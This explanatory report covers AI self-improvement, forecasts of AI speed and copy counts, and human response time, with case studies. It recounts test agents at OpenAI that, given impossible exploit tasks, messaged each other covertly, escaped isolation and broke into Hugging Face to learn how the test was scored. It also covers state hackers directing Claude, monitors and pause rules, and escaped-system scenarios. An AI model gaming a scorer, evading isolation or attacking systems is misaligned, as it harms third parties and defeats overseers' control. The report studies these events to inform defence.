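Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI did not clearly raise engineers' productivity. If Claude now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported, each point has added about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.59 of a further point, then another 0.34, and so on. The total approaches 2.4 points, so the feedback amplifies progress but doesn't sustain it. If the true gain were only twofold, the upper limit in Anthropic's risk report, each point would have added about 4% and the total would be only 1.4. To reach the 15% threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

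A recent rise might not show in the average. Cunningham and colleagues think each point probably adds more to research now than it used to, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose. They list several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fade, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

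The model counts extra speed as extra research effort, not as a better index score. A company that makes its agents ten times faster gets a one-time increase in research of at most tenfold, and less if people or chips limit it. For speed gains to keep compounding, the faster agents must find ways to make their successors faster still. Claude's work on training programs is a small example of such a step. Agents may do well at such easily checked work, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that it could produce only a "growth spurt". If training needs two equally expensive processes and agents make one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of just 1.8. The other process then accounts for most of the remaining cost, as in Amdahl's law.

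Speed also matters because it shortens each cycle of AI self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the strength of the feedback and the length of a development cycle as separate quantities. Strength determines whether improvements grow or fade from one cycle to the next, while length determines how quickly this happens in calendar time. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless cycle length rapidly approaches zero.

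A fixed delay is enough to prevent that. In Chalmers's example, the first doubling of speed takes two years of design work, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose that making and installing the new chips adds three months to every doubling. The first ten doublings then take six and a half years, and each one after that takes about three months. Speed would still increase 16-fold every year, but it would never become infinite. To stop this rapid rise as well, progress would have to get harder about as fast as the designers sped up.

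Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that waste and repetition will increase as companies add agents and chips, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. The coordination failures among agents so far fit this prediction, although nobody has measured how these losses grow in a research organisation as large as Anthropic's.

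Money could ease some of the limits, because better models bring in more revenue to spend on chips and data. The world's supply of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But this larger loop also depends on customers, power stations and planning approval. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that faster model development does not remove such obstacles, because companies depend on other people to approve and adopt what they build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

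## Forecasts of machine speed and what they assume

Forecasts of how fast AI systems could think range from about five times human speed to more than ten thousand times. Estimates of how many copies could run at once range from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions. Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters answering different questions. Some estimate what physics allows, some extrapolate measured trends, and others describe one possible future and attach numbers to it.

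This report has already introduced Bostrom, Steinhardt, and Yudkowsky and Soares. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. It estimates how many copies of an AI system a developer could run. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats a forecast from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

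| Forecast | Speed, in multiples of a person | Copies | Method | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10,000 or 1 million | None given | Thought experiment | Someone can run a brain emulation that fast |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | About 1 | Several hundred million for a year | Training cost divided by running cost | A human-level system needs 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 5 (range 0.5 to 20), or 125 at lower throughput | Enough for 1.8 million years of work (range 0.4 to 10 million) | Measured speeds and trends, extended to 2030 | Growth in computing and training data continues |
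| AI 2027, 2025 | 30, then 50 six months later | 200,000, then 300,000 | Scenario with a hardware model | The company spends 6% of its computing on AI researchers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | 10,000 or more | None given | Comparison of transistors with neurons | 1,000 operations in a row can replace one spike |
| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | 10 to 100 | Millions | Projected size of computing clusters in about 2027 | The chips that trained a model can run it |

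### What physics allows

An emulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, according to a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom is illustrating what such speeds would mean, and in that passage he gives no date for reaching them and no reason to expect one speed rather than another.

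Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for their figure of 10,000 and explain it further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book. They imagine circuits that record which neurons are firing and fixed wiring that determines which will fire next. They concede that the simplest machine of this kind would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, and that it couldn't learn. They allow 1,000 sequential operations for each spike to cover the missing detail. They present the result as a claim about what is physically possible, using today's transistors as a lower bound.

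Arguments like these can show that human speed is not a natural limit, as Gwern also argues. But knowing a physical limit isn't enough to predict when anyone will get near it or what that would cost, so the speeds of 2026 products neither confirm nor refute the figure of 10,000.

### Steinhardt's forecast of speed

Steinhardt based his forecast on measurements from April 2023, when he timed several models counting upwards from one and separated the initial delay from the steady writing rate. GPT-4 wrote 370 words a minute and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 1,200, compared with his estimate of 380 for human thought. He reasoned that by 2030 larger models would be slower, while better chips and software would make them faster. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very unsure which effect would be larger.

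His median guess was five times human speed, roughly the speed beyond which he expected customers to benefit little. His 25th and 75th percentiles were 0.5 and 20 times human speed, a range he thought was probably too narrow.

Steinhardt's median forecast of five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol's implied Standard speed had already passed that in 2026, at 54 tokens a second, so the median looks slightly low, though Sol's speed is well within his range. Extending the line from GPT-4's 8 tokens a second in 2023 through Sol's 54 would be risky because most of the gain came in the first year. Erdil's figure for economical service was already 50 in 2024.

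Steinhardt also forecast that a developer could raise the speed to 125 times a person's by accepting a fivefold loss of throughput. He assumed that raising speed *k*²-fold reduces throughput *k*-fold, and here *k* = 5. The resulting speed, about 1,050 tokens a second, looks attainable before 2030. OpenAI's Ultrafast service reaches up to 750 tokens a second with a leading model, and Amazon claims 2,200 for Ergo. It is more doubtful that the loss of throughput would be only fivefold, because in SemiAnalysis's tests on Nvidia chips, a tenfold gain in speed cut output per chip by a factor of about thirty.

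Speed is easily confused with the number of copies, as happened in one of Steinhardt's calculations. He first wrote that the developer could swap 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed for 360,000 at 125 times. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate, noticed the error. If each copy works 25 times faster while total output falls to a fifth, the number of copies has to fall 125-fold, to 14,400. Steinhardt agreed and corrected the figure.

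### Where the 1.8 million years come from

Steinhardt's estimate of total work scales up his calculation for GPT-3. Because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model,

tokens the training budget could run = 3 × tokens in the training data

A developer that trains on more data can therefore run the finished model for longer on the same budget. Steinhardt's calculation for 2030 has five steps:

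1. He started from GPT-3's 3,400 years.
2. He expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10²⁸ operations, 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. This was a midpoint between a published trend and a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus.
3. Under a rule that DeepMind found with its Chinchilla model, developers get the best results by enlarging the model and its data in equal proportion. The data then grows with the square root of the budget, or about 180-fold, which gives 620,000 years.
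4. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its budget. Correcting for that gives 2.5 million years.
5. Good text might run out, so he reduced the 180 to about 100 and arrived at 1.8 million years.

The last step is slightly off, because 3,400 × 4 × 100 is about 1.4 million. The difference hardly matters in a range of 0.4 to 10 million, but the supply of data matters a lot. In his most pessimistic case, a shortage of high-quality text limits the growth to eightfold, and the total falls to about 110,000 years.

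The formula also allows an early test of the forecast. A total of 1.8 million years corresponds to about 160 trillion tokens of training data. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That corresponds to roughly 400,000 years, the bottom of Steinhardt's range, five years before his forecast date. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* supports his other main assumption, arguing that growth in computing can continue until 2030 unless investors lose confidence, regulation tightens, or chips or energy run short.

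Steinhardt's claim about how soon the work would be finished is weaker. He wrote that 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. But that work requires as much computation as training did, so on the same chips it would take as long as training, however fast each copy runs. If training lasted 1.2 years, the limit he uses elsewhere, the developer would need six times as many chips to finish in 2.4 months.

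### How much work is that?

To make 1.8 million years of work easier to picture, the researcher Rose Hadshar calculated how many people it would take to do the same work in 2.4 months. She assumed that people work eight hours a day, five days a week and 50 weeks a year, while the model never stops. The answer was about 40 million people, which is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and close to Germany's labour force of 44 million.

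If the work takes 1.2 years, the equivalent workforce falls to about 6.6 million people. The model would still do about 4,100 years of work a day, compared with a little under 200 for all the world's AI researchers, by Hadshar's count. One of her readers calculated that nine billion people working eight hours would do more than 8 million years of work in a day, so the model's forecast output is large for one company but a small fraction of humanity's.

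These comparisons measure how many hours of work the model does, but not how much it accomplishes in them. Steinhardt warned against thinking of the model as a sped-up human, since it would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He also guessed that it could work for only several human-equivalent days before someone had to steer it. At five times human speed, it would need steering after several hours.

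Karnofsky's estimate is far higher. He supposed that a developer uses 10³⁰ operations, perhaps around 2036, to train a system that needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That would be enough to run 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He adapted the numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need.

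Steinhardt thought his own method would give about 18 million years for the same training budget. Under the Chinchilla rule, a larger budget calls for a larger model, which takes more compute to run. Karnofsky instead assumed that running the model would take a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her central estimate and the same training budget, his answer would be about 30 million years, so most of the gap between his figure and Steinhardt's comes from the uncertain estimate of running compute.

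### What scenarios can show

In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model in March 2027 at 30 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the hardware calculation behind this, starting with a hypothetical chip that has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes a second, and a model with 10 trillion parameters. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Running 1,000 copies is 30 times faster but produces about a fifteenth as much text in total. Steinhardt's rule would give a smaller loss of output for the same speedup, and even the *Compute Forecast* result assumes fast enough links between the chips.

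Other parts of the scenario are less well supported. The 6% share of computing comes from a part of the *Compute Forecast* that the paper labels a best guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that each automated programmer uses about eight copies of the model. That would make 25,000 programmers, but the scenario has 50,000.

In the AI 2027 scenario, experiments still have to wait for computing power, so progress in algorithms speeds up by far less than the number of AI copies multiplied by their speed. Its 50,000 AI programmers, each 30 times faster than a person, speed up that progress only fourfold. By September, 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed raise this to about fiftyfold. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that the acceleration happens inside a data centre, so it avoids most physical obstacles, such as the time it takes to build factories.

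A detailed scenario is useful for checking whether a set of assumptions fits together and what would follow if they were all true, but it can't show that they are likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their scenario as close to the most likely course of events, though their median dates are later than the dates in the scenario.

Amodei supports his forecast with less calculation. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software might slow them down. Elsewhere in the same essay, he imagines 50 million geniuses and says that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but then assumes they take only ten cognitive actions for each one a human takes. He doesn't explain the difference. He also assumes the geniuses are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, so even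 if his forecast came true, it would not show what speed and a large number of copies can do without better judgement.

### How many copies could have run in 2026?

Companies rarely publish how many copies they run, but the hardware sets a limit. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that all the world's AI chips together could read 70 million terabytes a second from memory. That is as much as 97,000 of AI 2027's hypothetical chips, which could run

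97,000 × 440 ≈ 43 million copies

at 45 tokens a second each, or about five times condensed inner speech. A company with 15% of the world's total could run about 6 million.

These are upper limits. They assume that every chip generates text all day, that none is used for training, and that software uses all the available bandwidth, although even TileRT used no more than a third. They also assume that each copy has only 20,000 tokens of context. An agent with a much longer context would need more memory, although a compact cache like DeepSeek-R1's would offset much of the increase.

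Even so, Amodei's "millions" looks possible for a company willing to stop most of its other work. His 50 million would have required more chips than the world had in March 2026. AI 2027's smaller number looks easier to reach. According to Epoch AI, total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year. If that continues until March 2027, a company with 15% to 20% of the world's computing could get 2.6 to 3.4 million terabytes a second from 6% of its share, and the scenario requires 2.9 million.

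Capacity for running agents is growing even faster than these chip totals. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. But a company with the hardware to run more copies won't necessarily use it that way. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform are less than a sixth of OpenBrain's 200,000, and Anthropic needs many of its chips for customers and training.

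By another measure, AI systems are still far behind people. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil suggested comparing the total arithmetic that each group performs. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴. For the year to March 2027, AI 2027 projects a world total equal to 38 million H100s, or about 3.8 × 10²² operations a second, which is about half a percent of the human total.

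### Will anyone pay for faster thought?

Even if all these forecasts are right about what speeds are possible, companies might not build systems that fast. When GPT-4 was the leading model, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that buyers would usually choose quality over speed. GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, but people still preferred it for many tasks. He expected this preference to continue as models took on harder problems, with developers using each hardware improvement to produce better answers instead of faster ones.

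Barnett guessed that AI systems would end up no more than 10 to 100 times faster than people at the most complex economic decisions, such as those a chief executive makes. They might even be slower at some very important tasks, because a better decision would be worth the wait. Erdil's point that faster models are usually less capable supports this view.

Another participant in the discussion replied that this could not last through an economic explosion. If the economy doubled every few weeks, companies would have to design and build factories extremely fast, and human-paced decisions would slow everything down. Barnett answered that being far from the physical limits of speed doesn't settle the question, because there may also be a lot of physical room for larger, better and slower models.

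The reply is persuasive about the direction, but it may not require speeds beyond Barnett's range. Suppose the economy doubles every four weeks and a factory takes six months to design at human speed. To finish the design in a tenth of the doubling time, or about three days, the designers would have to work roughly 65 times faster. A longer chain of decisions would require a larger speedup. No economy has grown nearly that fast, so nobody can yet test the claim.

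Barnett's choice between speed and quality leaves out price, as the fast services of 2026 show. OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds, and customers can pay more for a faster one. Some people also accept worse results for speed. Willison found that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, for which OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens a second, drew a much worse pelican on a bicycle than the slower regular model did. He still valued the fast model because its quick responses let him keep his concentration.

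But these services don't refute Barnett. Ultrafast is at most about 90 times as fast as condensed inner speech, which is within his range, and most people use a speed close to Standard. Developers have also used faster hardware to let models such as Claude Opus 5 think for longer, as he predicted. Better evidence against him would be companies moving their hardest and most valuable decisions to systems hundreds of times faster than people, even though slower, better ones were available.

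### Changing one assumption at a time

The choice of human baseline can change a forecast more than several years of hardware progress would. AI 2027 puts human thought at 10 words a second, while Steinhardt uses 380 words a minute, or about 6.3 a second. In *Ultra Instinct*, Jang (2025) converts Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second into one token a second, assuming that each token is a choice among 1,024 possibilities and so carries 10 bits. By Shannon's estimate, a token of ordinary English carries only about 4 bits, so 2.5 tokens a second is a fairer conversion.

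| Baseline for human thought | Tokens per second | Sol at Standard speed | Sol on Ultrafast | Steinhardt's 1.8 million years become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits a second | 2.5 | 22 times | 300 times | 6 million |
| Condensed inner speech | 8.4 | 6 times | 90 times | 1.8 million |
| AI 2027's 10 words a second | 13 | 4 times | 56 times | 1.1 million |
| Expanded inner speech | 93 | 0.6 times | 8 times | 160,000 |

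The share of a job that copies can divide among themselves matters even more. If that share is *q*, and *n* copies each work *s* times as fast as a person, Amdahl's law gives a combined speed-up of

*s* ÷ ((1 − *q*) + *q* ÷ *n*)

The table applies this to the first workforce in AI 2027, to a tenth as many copies, and to the same number of copies at Steinhardt's speed. It assumes that the copies work as well as people and never wait for anything.

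| Share of the job that divides | 200,000 copies at 30 times | 20,000 copies at 30 times | 200,000 copies at 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 million | 600,000 | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 29,000 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 90% | 300 | 300 | 50 |

If just 1% of the job must be done in sequence, the speed-up falls from 6 million to 3,000, and removing nine-tenths of the copies barely changes it. Cutting the speed of each copy to a sixth cuts the speed-up to a sixth, however much of the job is sequential. So for most real projects, an error in the forecast of speed would matter much more than an equally large error in the number of copies.

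## What happens when machines act faster than people can respond

The forecasts disagree about how fast AI systems will become, but a system doesn't have to think 10,000 times faster than a person to be dangerous. It only has to finish doing harm before people can stop it. To stop it, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and then do it. They are too late if

time the harm takes < time to notice + time to decide + time to act

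Suppose a faulty program starts deleting a company's records and needs 20 minutes to delete them all. An alarm goes off after 5 minutes, the engineer on duty takes 10 minutes to work out that this isn't routine maintenance, and shutting the program down takes 2 more. She saves 15% of the records. If the program had run twice as fast, the same response would have saved nothing. Two copies running at the original speed, each deleting half the records, would have done the same damage, so for work that divides easily, running more copies is as dangerous as running faster. Responding in time matters most when nobody can undo the harm, and it matters little here if the company has a good backup.

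### The argument from slow motion

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks people find it hard to imagine what a large difference in speed means. When he described one way AI might cause a catastrophe, listeners would think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* instead recommends showing them a film in which people at a railway station move so slowly that they look almost like statues. He then asks listeners to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions 10 million times faster than people for a year. People would seem as still as plants to such systems, and he fears that a digital civilisation would give humans about as much consideration as humans give plants.

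The table shows how much thinking time a system would have during some ordinary human delays. The speeds of 6 and 90 are those of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's Standard and Ultrafast services, given as multiples of the speed of condensed inner speech.

| Human delay | 6 times human speed | 90 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second to press a key | 3 seconds | 45 seconds | 58 days |
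| A half-hour meeting | 3 hours | 45 hours | 570 years |
| Eight hours of sleep | 2 days | 30 days | 9,100 years |

The last column comes from comparing transistors with neurons, and no AI system is close to it. But one of Critch's readers worked out from the frame rates that the film slows people down only about 26 times, which is between the two speeds OpenAI sells. So the film is a better guide to the present than Critch's number for it. Another reader thought a hundredfold speed advantage was plausible and that most of the argument would still hold at that speed.

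A bigger weakness is that the film is about thinking, and harm usually requires action. A reader pointed out that moving a drone 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed. The argument also doesn't explain why fast systems would disregard people. It suggests that dangerous systems would be harder to control if they were fast, but a separate argument has to show that they would be dangerous.

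### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets have already had an accident that happened too fast for people to stop, involving programs much simpler than today's AI. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by the US regulators CFTC and SEC, traces the crash to a large investor's decision to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

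The investor used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavy trading made it sell faster, even when much of that trading was other programs passing the same contracts back and forth. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, carried out partly by hand, the same investor took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

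| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-Mini falls 5%, and a large fund that tracks the same index falls 6% |
| 2:45:28 | After a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second, the exchange's software pauses trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| About 2:48 | The E-Mini has risen by more than 40 points |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

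FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the rest, and many of them were trying to sell their own holdings.

The figure of 12.75 points in half a second comes from Senate testimony by the chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange (Duffy, 2010). A person needs about half a second to choose between a few keys, so no trader could have seen that fall and stopped it. The software could stop it because its designers had decided in advance what it should do. The five-second pause in trading gave buyers enough time to return, though a committee could not have discussed anything in that time.

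The pause applied only to futures contracts. Shares in individual companies kept trading elsewhere, and some briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later reversed much of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets. That June, exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they started to replace this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price.

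Working out what had happened took much longer than the crash. Regulators published their full findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Even then the account was incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing orders he never meant to fill, which they said had contributed to the crash.

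### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents caused a slower but more complicated emergency in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. But many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way.

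Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other messages in a service meant to supply them with software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

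The following timeline, in UTC, comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' messages, but they advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the software service offline and then rebuilds it |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up new message boards |
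| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
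| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The agents copied four private collections of source code and obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models or data. METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, but thinks an unrelated process probably shut them down, which would mean the biggest interruption to the attack was accidental.

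### How much of the harm came from speed?

The agents' pace was less extraordinary than their number. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most happened on a single day, but even if all had, the average would have been one every five seconds. People working in shifts could have typed that many commands, though they would have struggled to choose them as quickly.

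The attack lasted about 58 hours, from when the agents first obtained confidential data to their last recorded action. A rough calculation suggests that if they had worked at half the speed and Hugging Face had locked them out when it did, they would have got only as far as they actually did by the morning of 12 July, when they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines but had not yet copied the source code. At a tenth of the speed, they would have had some passwords but would not have run any commands. The calculation assumes that every step slows down equally and that Hugging Face would have noticed a slower attack just as soon, though it might have taken longer.

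The number of agents mattered because all of them could use what one discovered. A single agent found both the leaked passwords that the attack began with and the first way to extract confidential data. The stolen data reached the message board in only 26 minutes. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have achieved alone. But the attack may not have needed 700 agents, since a few of them made the important discoveries.

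Misconfiguration and human error did the most to make the attack possible. OpenAI had given the agents a shared password, which let them use the software service as a message board. Its staff had also seen warnings, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, which was ample time to stop the test. When OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, its incident-response leaders had not understood why the message board mattered.

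In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the test. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that made the mistake. There is also little independent evidence about the missed warnings, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period around the attack, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes.

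The causes depended on each other, so dividing the blame into percentages would be misleading. Better isolation would probably have kept even large numbers of fast agents inside the test. Given the isolation OpenAI had, the number of agents made it likely that one would find a way out, and their speed affected how much they could take before Hugging Face shut them out.

The agents also showed poor judgement in all this. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't use this method because they assumed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had found each answer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. A research project based on that error would have failed, but the break-in succeeded. Speed and numbers may therefore make up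 for poor judgement more easily in causing damage than in doing useful work.

### When people want the harm

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, but in an earlier case people did direct the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state sponsored it.

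Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. People chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. No person could work at that rate, but it was the combined rate of groups of copies sharing the work, so it doesn't show how fast any one copy was thinking.

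The hackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to verify its account. If the account is right, the work left to the hackers slowed the campaign but didn't protect the victims, since the hackers making the decisions wanted the attack to succeed. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic took ten days to work out its full extent and banned accounts as it found them.

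### Defenders gain speed too

Defenders can use fast systems too. Hugging Face's monitoring software used a language model to separate real warnings from routine ones, which helped reveal the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an emergency.

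METR's investigation would also have been impossible without AI. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading at average speed would need about 34 working years to read them all. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days and used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. But the model made mistakes that took some time to catch, such as leaving out a large amount of data. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

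Fast analysis therefore shortens the time it takes to notice a problem more reliably than the time it takes to decide what to do. Someone still has to judge whether the analysis is right before cutting off customers or shutting down a service. A company can let software make that decision, as the futures exchange did, but then a false alarm causes damage just as quickly. Defenders do have one advantage in that they can search their own systems for weaknesses before anyone attacks. OpenAI plans to use its models to do this continuously.

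### Can operators slow down or stop their systems?

An operator can switch off a system that runs on its own computers. OpenAI could do this to its agents and Hugging Face could not, but in July that ability was of little use until OpenAI noticed the problem. About 205 hours passed between the agents' first theft of confidential data and OpenAI's first move to stop the tests. OpenAI took more than 199 of those hours to notice the problem, and only five and a half passed after the alert.

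In those five and a half hours, while OpenAI's staff investigated, agents in its own systems read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and took control of one of the underlying machines. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but six days later they found another version still running.

OpenAI has since set faster targets. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. On 11 July, a pause after an hour would have come too late to keep the stolen data off the message board, but it would have stopped the agents ten hours before they ran their first command. OpenAI says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

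Slowing a system down also gives people more time, but to make a one-minute harmful act last an hour, an operator would have to slow the system 60-fold and lose most of the reason for using it. Checking dangerous actions before they happen slows the system much less. Anthropic uses a monitor to do this for its own agents, usually within seconds. Because the check comes before the harm, the system's speed doesn't matter as long as the monitor detects the danger.

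Competition may weaken such controls. One of Critch's readers argued that AI systems that can work around people, and people who delegate more decisions to AI, will have an advantage over those that wait for human approval. A company that pauses for an hour after every doubtful alarm may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Would an escaped system be slow?

The highest serial speeds need specialised hardware, which few data centres have. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the engineer who imagined a chip with a multiplier for every weight concluded that an AI system that escaped onto ordinary computers would be so much slower than government systems with this hardware that they could easily hunt it down. Governments could also keep track of who owned the fastest machines.

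Another reader replied that these defending systems would have to exist, be capable enough, and try to do their job, all of which depends on people having already learned to control them. The reader also thought that a capable system might redesign its software to run well on older chips, and that special hardware might be common by then. The engineer doubted that clever software could make up for such a large hardware gap. Neither had evidence about a real escaped system.

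The attack on Hugging Face suggests a simpler problem with the hardware objection. The agents acted on other companies' computers while the models controlling them kept running on OpenAI's hardware. A system connected to the internet can do harm elsewhere without moving its weights, so it can keep whatever speed its operator gives it. The objection is stronger against a system that tries to survive after its operator switches it off. Even then, the system could write at roughly the Standard speed if it could get enough ordinary AI chips.

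### Which threats depend on speed?

A useful test is whether the same harm could happen if the system thought and acted at human pace.

| Threat | What speed adds | At human pace |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway trading | Prices fall before traders can step in | Flash crashes mostly disappear, but ordinary crashes remain |
| Breaking into computer systems | Attackers reach more before anyone locks them out | Remains, since criminals and spies already do it |
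| Mass persuasion or fraud | Little, because victims read and reply at their own pace | Remains if there are enough copies |
| Developing a weapon | Quicker planning, but not quicker growth or manufacture | Remains, and takes longer |
| Handing over important decisions to AI | Pressure to remove the people who slow the work down | Remains, with less pressure |

Only the first of these is mainly a problem of speed. For most of the others, slower systems would give people more time to respond but would not remove the threat.

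Many of the worst plans people worry about need slow physical steps, such as building a factory or growing something in a laboratory. Some of Critch's readers thought this made his argument misleading. Others replied that a fast system could hold many jobs at once, set up companies and pay people to do the physical work. The employees would still work at human speed, so the plan might take months, and people could stop it in that time, but only if they noticed it. In July, noticing was the slowest part of OpenAI's response.
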